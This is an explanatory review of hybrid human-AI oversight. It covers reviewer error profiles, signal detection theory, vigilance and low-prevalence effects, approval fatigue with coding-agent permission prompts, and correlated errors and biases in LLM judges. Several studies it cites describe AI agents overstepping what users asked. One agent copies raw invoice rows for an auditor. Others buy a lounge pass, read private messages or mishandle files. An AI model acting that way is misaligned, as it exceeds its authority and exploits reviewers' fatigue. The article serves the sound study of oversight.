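# How human and machine errors combine in hybrid oversight of complex decisions

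## What hybrid oversight is and the terms needed to follow it

In hybrid oversight, people and AI systems both help check a decision or the output of another AI system. Organisations use it when there is more material than people can read, or when the material is too long or difficult for either people or machines to check reliably on their own. In a simple fact-checking case, a reviewer has to say whether one sentence in a chatbot's answer is accurate. The reviewer can search the web and can also see the sources, reasoning or verdict of a second AI system that has already researched the sentence.

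Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, set up this situation at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, the company's language model. Their fact-checking system split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict as the system's answer. The system's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

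The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time when several raters decided by majority. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. Using the raters' majority verdict on those 280 sentences and the system's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly than by the system alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best performers on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

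### Reviewers and their errors

The fact-checking case has three parties. Gemini is the overseen system, the raters are the human reviewers, and the fact-checking model is the machine reviewer. The overseen system and the machine reviewer are easy to confuse because both are AI and may share an underlying model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with a hospital example. A radiologist carries out the task with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist carries out the oversight by auditing the diagnoses, perhaps with software that flags possible misdiagnoses. The material under review need not come from an AI. A person and a machine can both read the same X-ray, and combining their answers poses much the same problem.

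A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A missed fault is a bad item that the reviewer passes, such as a false sentence marked accurate. A false alarm is a good item that the reviewer rejects. Two reviewers can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are false. Anna catches 50 of the false sentences and rejects no true ones, while Ben catches all 100 but also rejects 50 true ones. Both are right on 95% of the sentences.

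Anna and Ben differ in their error profiles, meaning which cases a reviewer gets wrong, in which direction and with what confidence. The definition includes confidence because a hesitant error gives somebody a reason to look again, which a confident one usually does not.

Complementarity means that the combination is more accurate than either member alone. This is a demanding standard. If help from the fact-checking system had raised individual raters' accuracy from 75% to 85%, a large improvement, they would still have been less accurate than the system alone. The combination Jain and colleagues tested met the standard, since its 89.3% accuracy exceeded both 87.7% and 80.6%.

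Hybrid oversight can be worth having without complementarity. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, a person spots inadequate behaviour by the system and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person relies on the system appropriately, and at best the two together outperform either one alone. A hospital might reasonably settle for error detection if the errors its staff catch are the dangerous ones.

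### Ways of joining two reviewers

Most practical schemes are versions or mixtures of a few basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens | Whose judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A person checks every item unaided | The human's |
| Machine alone | An AI system checks every item | The machine's |
| Routing | A rule, often a cut-off on the machine's confidence, selects one reviewer's answer for each item | The machine's on some items, the human's on the rest |
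| Assistance | The person sees machine-made material, such as evidence or a verdict, before judging | The human's |
| Separate judgements with a fixed rule | Both judge every item without seeing the other's answer, and a rule combines the two | Both, through the rule |
| Machine screening | The machine checks every item and sends only the suspicious ones to a person | The machine's on items it passes, the human's on items it flags |

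Authors use different terms for these methods. Jain and colleagues use "hybridisation" both for routing and for averaging the two reviewers' ratings, and computer scientists often study routing under the name "learning to defer". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by timing. Assistance takes effect before the human makes a judgement, while hybridisation selects between human and machine answers that already exist.

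Timing matters because it determines what a designer can predict. If two reviewers have already judged the same items separately, anyone with the correct answers can calculate how a given routing rule would have performed. The effect of assistance can't be calculated this way, because the machine's material changes what the person thinks and how hard the person looks, sometimes to the point of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The designer has to run a new test with assisted people. Even routing is less predictable in live use than on paper, because a person who receives only the hard cases may not perform on them as before. Jain and colleagues criticise earlier routing research for treating human performance as fixed.

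Fixed rules trade one kind of error for the other. Under the rule "reject if either reviewer objects", a fault is missed only when both reviewers miss it, but a false alarm by either one causes a wrong rejection. "Reject only if both object" has the opposite effect. A fixed rule may not improve accuracy at all. With Anna and Ben, the first rule reproduces Ben's answers and the second reproduces Anna's, so accuracy stays at 95% either way. They disagree on exactly 100 sentences, of which 50 are false and 50 true, and their verdicts alone don't show which are which. Someone who knew whom to believe on each of those sentences would score 100%. A routing rule is meant to supply that knowledge, usually from the reviewers' confidence.

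Machine screening saves the most human time when faults are rare, because people read only what the machine flags. But this also means nobody sees the faults the machine misses. Routing by confidence has a similar gap, because nobody reviews the errors the machine makes with high confidence.

Designers can also combine the arrangements. Jain and colleagues added assistance to routing by showing raters the search results and quotations the system had found for its low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy then reached 91.3%.

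### From Fitts's list to the ironies of automation

The wish to give people and machines the work that suits each of them is much older than modern AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on air traffic control for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed eleven abilities. People surpassed the machines of the day at:

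- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- remembering large amounts over long periods and recalling what was relevant
- reasoning inductively, from examples to general rules
- exercising judgement.

Machines were better at:

- responding quickly and with great or precise force
- repetitive work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- deductive reasoning, including calculation
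- doing many things at once.

Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever party does it better. Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious, and warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) report that Fitts himself came to call the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading". They still defend the list because they think it captures the main regularity of automation in very few words. The critics they answer argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses. In these critics' view, giving a job to a computer to remove a human weakness also changes the remaining work and creates new weaknesses there.

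The fact-checking results show a different limit of dividing work by function. Weighing evidence and judging a claim would clearly have counted as human work in 1951. The DeepMind system now does this better than the raters over the whole set of sentences, but worse on roughly one sentence in seven. The work has to be divided between individual cases of the same function, which a list of functions can't do, and someone has to find out which cases the system judges better and which the raters do.

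Fitts and colleagues also thought people made poor monitors. They considered having machines control traffic while people watched and stood ready to take over, but expected this to work badly in many settings. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and in an emergency they cannot decide well without a current picture of the traffic. They therefore reversed the usual proposal and suggested that, in general, "machines should monitor humans".

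Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed this worry into a full argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave that same operator to watch the machine and do whatever they could not work out how to automate.

Bainbridge saw two obstacles to having a person monitor an automated system, limited attention and limited competence. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. A computer can also weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify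 its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is also a weak basis for overruling it, so Bainbridge concluded that the monitor's task was impossible.

She did not propose removing the person. She argued that dividing tasks by relative strength, as in Fitts's list, was no longer sufficient because it ignored how to keep the human effective. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

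Of her two obstacles, the problem of competence applies almost unchanged to the review of AI output. The half-hour limit on watching a motionless dial does not transfer directly, because a fact-checker must give a verdict on every sentence. But a reviewer who finds one fault in a thousand items is in a comparable position to someone watching the dial.

### Scalable and amplified oversight

AI-safety researchers encountered the same difficulty in training language models, which developers do partly with human ratings of the models' answers. If raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. Work on this problem is usually called scalable oversight, a term with several meanings.

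The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and gives the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one source of the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the 2016 paper as being about making good use of limited human oversight. Later work put more emphasis on overseeing machines that are more capable than people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

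Since no such system existed then, Bowman and colleagues proposed studying tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI cannot. In their experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. This result showed complementarity with the simplest form of assistance, though the models are now several generations old.

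*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term in another sense, to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, possibly in a chain. When the overseer had much less general ability than the system it oversaw, the chains had an estimated success rate of 51.7% in a debate game and about 10% in a game about hidden flaws in code.

"Amplified oversight" is a newer name for using AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI. Jain and colleagues adopt it instead of "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest spreading oversight over a large number of items. Difficulty and volume are separate problems, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source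 AI projects, they found that output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. Comments per line only roughly measure attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and write nothing, but the decline is consistent with reviewers being overwhelmed. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes similar pressure in military systems that leave the last decision to people but cut the time for the whole process from hours to minutes or even seconds.

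Routing and screening mainly help with volume, because they reduce the number of items a person must judge. Assistance is meant more to help with difficult judgments, and it may give the person more to read.

### Can each cover the other's weakness?

Human reviewers have limited time and attention. The machine reviewer doesn't have these limits, but it is unreliable on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful, scoring 60.5% on the low-confidence sentences. The hope behind hybrid oversight is that the machine can do most of the work while people correct its errors.

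Shi and colleagues tested that hope on 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to checks for deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The two failed on different items often enough that a perfect choice between their answers would have scored 78.0%. On average, the study's routing methods achieved almost none of that possible gain. Assistance helped raters on some tasks and hurt them on others, and assisted raters corrected fewer of the model's errors than unaided raters did.

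## How human reviewers err: overload, fatigue and rare faults

The unaided committees in Shi and colleagues' study were wrong on more than a third of the items. We can't tell from this error rate alone whether the raters couldn't distinguish good items from bad ones, or noticed something odd and let it pass. Better evidence helps someone who can't see the fault, while someone who is too reluctant to object may need different incentives or a better idea of how common faults are. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two problems.

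### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a sound item sometimes arouses more suspicion than a faulty one. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer raises an alarm, so a stricter criterion produces fewer alarms.

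Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of faults the reviewer catches) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of sound items the reviewer flags):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults and flags 5% of sound items has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.2, which is close to neutral. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag items and flags only 1% of sound ones, the share of faults caught falls to 73%, even though the reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones hasn't changed. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires higher sensitivity.

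Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that detections may fall because people become less sensitive to targets or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. Telling these causes apart requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but the paper notes that common laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to do so.

### Decline over a long watch

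In Norman Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They noticed fewer double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay close attention had no effect. Mackworth published his first results in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

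Raja Parasuraman's experiments in the 1970s tested why people detect fewer signals the longer they monitor. People listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms both fell over time in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that people became less willing to report a signal. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only when they had to compare tones with a remembered standard at the faster rate.

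In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this loss may be an artefact. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can lower only their hits, so the calculated sensitivity (d′) falls. Thomson's team asked people to spot names of four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

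The person may also simply have stopped looking for a while. Someone daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which in the data resembles a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. One reanalysis of a large dataset allowed for such lapses and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to them. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity loss should not be dismissed altogether, and they doubt that a single explanation will cover every task.

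The stricter criterion is the safest of these findings to rely on when organising review work. The case for lost sensitivity is strongest for work that resembles Parasuraman's fast comparison task. Checking a quick stream of answers against a remembered guideline has a similar structure, though results from experiments with tones may not carry over exactly.

### When faults are rare

Reviewers can also miss faults when they have only just started work. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images in an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists,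 airport screeners and drivers among those who show it.

People miss rare faults mainly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting them, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is perhaps somewhat smaller.

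When faults are rare, a reviewer might become stricter about what to flag because most alarms can be false. Suppose 1 case in 200 is faulty, and a reviewer catches 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 cases, 50 are faulty and the reviewer catches 45 of them. The reviewer also flags 5% of the 9,950 sound cases, or about 498. Only about 8% of the alarms (45 of 543) are real.

Someone has to investigate each alarm, and eleven times out of twelve they find nothing wrong. The reviewer learns that raising an alarm usually wastes a colleague's time, so the easiest response is to wait for stronger evidence before objecting. In the table, the reviewer's sensitivity stays at 2.9 and only the criterion changes.

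| Sound cases flagged | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 36 | 100 | 27% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 10 | 69% | 99.6% |
| None (approves everything) | 0 | 0 | – | 99.5% |

Of the three active reviewers, the strictest has the highest accuracy and raises alarms that are most often correct, but misses 28 faults. The most lenient catches 45 faults and misses 5, yet is less accurate than someone who approves everything without reading it. An organisation that judges reviewers by accuracy, or by complaints about false alarms, therefore encourages them not to raise alarms.

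Reviewers can be right to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm when faults are rare. To minimise total harm in this example, a reviewer should raise an alarm when the evidence is at least 199 × (harm from a false alarm ÷ harm from a missed fault) times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. If both errors are equally harmful, the evidence must favour a fault by 199 to 1. If a missed fault is 199 times as harmful as a false alarm, any evidence that favours a fault is enough. Problems arise when the reviewer bears the consequences of false alarms and somebody else bears those of missed faults. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, though rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

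Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback on every item, so the laboratory figures may overstate their shift. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count milder cases as targets. For example, as rudeness becomes rare, a rater looking for rude chatbot answers might start to flag answers that are merely curt.

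In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, the strict criterion in the pooled data partly reflects inattention.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms, as a more lenient criterion would. A later section covers seeded test faults, which apply a similar idea to everyday review.

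### Too much to read

In visual search, all the evidence is in one picture, but a person reviewing an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks step by step with tools such as a browser or email) often needs evidence from many earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

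In one experiment, each participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Twenty people saw a conventional prompt with a short description, and another 20 saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. With the short prompt, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. With the log, they approved 32.5% and 87.5%. If we treat a refusal as an alarm and pool each group's decisions, d′, which measures how well people distinguished forbidden from legitimate requests, is about 1.3 with the short prompt and 1.6 with the log. The log also made people more willing to refuse requests in general.

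With this improvement, the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. Suppose a reviewer has one hour and 220 requests, and anything unread goes through. The reviewer can handle all 220 at the faster pace but only about 93 at the slower one. If the error rates stayed the same and half the requests were forbidden, the faster reviewer would stop about 50 forbidden requests and the slower one about 31. Under this kind of time pressure, a reviewer may reasonably skim, even though each decision is worse.

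A full record can also make an error hard to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Nine of them found the agent's text and screenshots too long or repetitive. Among runs that did not hit technical problems or the time limit, person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

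More reading doesn't help if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent wrote short functions for its users, some with a "silent" defect that the ready-made tests available to users didn't catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a 36-person study of this kind, people missed silent defects and felt confident because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that would expose a fault. This is a failure of sensitivity, so a more suspicious reviewer who ran the same tests would reject more good code along with the bad.

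Software companies now face the volume problem. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and the share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by people, so the company wasn't keeping up by having people review each change less carefully.

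Reviewers elsewhere also report pressure. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI-assisted review had removed the difficulty for the developers it surveyed. Interviews suggested that rising volume had led people to try AI review.

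### Too many alarms and approvals

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many false alarms that they stop investigating alarms properly. In the base-rate example, it would affect whoever follows up the 543 alarms. Approval fatigue is a similar problem for people who must approve a machine's actions in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, after many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

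The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They evidently push back on some questions, although plans may need changing more often than commands.

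Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. The company also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity. Still, after 50 prompts, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, which is 3% of the time. This suggests that, if the two groups behave alike, tired testers were hardly reading the commands.

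People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. Bad actions were common in this experiment, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on average on all 18 decisions combined, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts. The low-prevalence effect and fatigue would both predict the better result, but the people and tasks differed too much to attribute it to either.

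*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) traced 400 developers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in real projects. As the developers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The changes they reviewed hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. These figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed, and experienced reviewers may have learned where comments were unnecessary. But practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

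Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even an alert user had little basis for refusing.

### What several human reviewers can repair

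Asking several people and taking a majority vote works well against human error when they make mistakes on different items. In Yan's experiment, 34 participants judged the same seven unauthorised actions. Between 7 and 12 people approved each of six actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The average participant blocked 59.6% of the seven actions, but a majority vote of the whole group would have blocked those six, or 86%.

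The seventh action was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 participants approved it, although the user hadn't asked for a call. Most of them probably thought it was helpful, and some readers will agree. If the call counts as a fault, voting makes the error more likely, because one randomly chosen participant approves it 88% of the time and a majority of three approves it 96% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever most people already think about an item, including a shared misunderstanding of the rules.

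Real groups of raters make some errors independently and share others. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, majority voting raised the raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. A majority vote of just three raters would have been right about 84% of the time if their errors had been unrelated, so some sentences evidently misled many raters at once.

Rare faults and fatigue are a particular problem for majority votes because they make all reviewers less likely to object. If three of Anthropic's testers had seen the same dangerous command, and each had a 13.6% chance of refusing it, independently of the others, a majority would have stopped it only 5% of the time. A rule letting any one of them block the command would have stopped it a little over a third of the time. But under that rule, three independent reviewers who each flag 5% of sound cases would together flag about 14% of them.

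No voting rule can supply evidence that all the reviewers lack. The short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment didn't show that the agent had built the auditor's file from raw invoice rows, so even a hundred reviewers who saw only that prompt would have to guess where the file came from.

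## How machine reviewers err: confident mistakes and errors shared between models

A person who approves a bad request late in a long session might have refused it an hour earlier. Different people tend to make such slips on different items, so a colleague or a second look often catches them. A language model doesn't tire and treats the thousandth item the same way as the first, so if it misjudges an item, it will usually misjudge that item again, and probably others like it.

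Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error repeats when it answers the same question again. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and each model answered each question several hundred times. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. In the typical model, the average error accounted for about 91% of the variation.

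Combining answers cancels only the errors that the copies don't share. Combining 30 copies of a model therefore gave an error just 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, whereas answers scattered evenly around the truth would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When the copies read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their answers moved 93% closer together, but the error they shared hardly changed. The models were fairly small, and they were estimating numbers, which differs from giving a verdict.

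Errors also repeat across similar cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Where all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes were wrongly reported contradictions, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the items.

Repeated mistakes are easier to find than scattered ones, because whoever finds one knows where to look for more. But a correction may not last. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared language models' ratings with those of human experts and found that the models' errors depended heavily on the combination of model and prompt. Changing the prompt may therefore remove one set of repeated mistakes and introduce another.

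### Where a machine's confidence comes from

Repeated mistakes would do less harm if the machine gave them low confidence. The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its verdict. Another is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the words "accurate" and "inaccurate", since a language model computes a probability for every possible next word.

A model's word probabilities can indicate a different level of confidence from the percentage it states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer model trained to detect certain behaviours in another model's transcripts. The observer's word probabilities separated transcripts with these behaviours from those without them better than the percentages it stated after reasoning did.

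A designer can also run the model many times and measure how far its answers agree, as Jain and colleagues did with their 50 runs per sentence. This is harder with free text, because two answers can have the same meaning in different words. A method called semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning and then calculates how widely they spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers in one group have an entropy of 0, an eight–two split has 0.72, and a five–five split has 1. With only two possible verdicts, entropy ranks items in the same order as simple agreement, so the method is more useful for open answers such as written critiques.

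Agreement and entropy both measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats across many samples. Other errors became much less frequent in larger models, but the repeated ones did not. All four types of detection method in the study were poor at finding them.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not prevent confident mistakes. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) sets out a test that compares a model's confidence on each question with how often its answers are right and how often they agree with each other. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its accuracy is 0% and its consistency is 100%. Confidence of 90% on that question would show that the model had learned to report its consistency rather than its accuracy.

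Researchers can also look for errors with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe might detect signs of an error that don't appear in the output, but training it requires answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that adding activations from a second model made repeated errors considerably easier to detect in three model families. The method relies on different models often repeating different errors, so it will help less where their errors coincide.

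### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are right, so 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

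Suppose a machine reviewer judges 500 easier items and 500 harder ones. It gets 475 of the easier items and 325 of the harder ones right, or 800 of 1,000 overall. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the same verdicts.

| Method | Confidence on easier items | Confidence on harder items | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 95% | 65% | Yes | 0.73 |
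| C | 99% | 90% | No | 0.73 |

Method A gives every item the same figure, 80%, and is perfectly calibrated because 80% of all the verdicts are right. But a router can't use that figure to choose which items to send to a person, because it doesn't distinguish the 200 wrong verdicts from the rest. Method C greatly overstates the machine's reliability on the harder items, yet it separates the items exactly as B does. A designer with enough marked answers could correct C by replacing 99% with 95% and 90% with 65%, but no such relabelling can improve A.

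Even method B leaves 25 confident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with 95% confidence. Good calibration implies some errors like these, since one in twenty answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong.

Real models sometimes come close to method A. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when models rated the difficulty of the items they were classifying, they rated nearly all of them as easy, and one model put all 250 items in the first two levels. Six of the seven models did make more errors on the items they rated harder, but the correlation between rated difficulty and error was only 0.18 to 0.31.

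### Biases of model judges

Developers often use a language model to mark another model's answers or choose the better of two, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Some of the judge's errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. When Kohli's nine models compared pairs of answers, all nine leaned towards the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against such bias. A designer can offset this by running each comparison in both orders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that model judges also favour wordy answers, and notes that human annotators sometimes show the same biases. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for longer answers.

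Model judges also favour their own output. A common precaution is to use a different model as the judge, and Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They needed a measure of how similarly two models err that doesn't rise merely because both are accurate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The basic measure is

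(observed match − match expected by chance) ÷ (1 − match expected by chance)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the result is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. This link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They did so because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which could explain part of the link. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on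 multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Shared mistakes are enough to produce such a bias. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. In oversight, a machine reviewer that shares a false belief with the system it checks will likewise accept the false claim, perhaps with high confidence.

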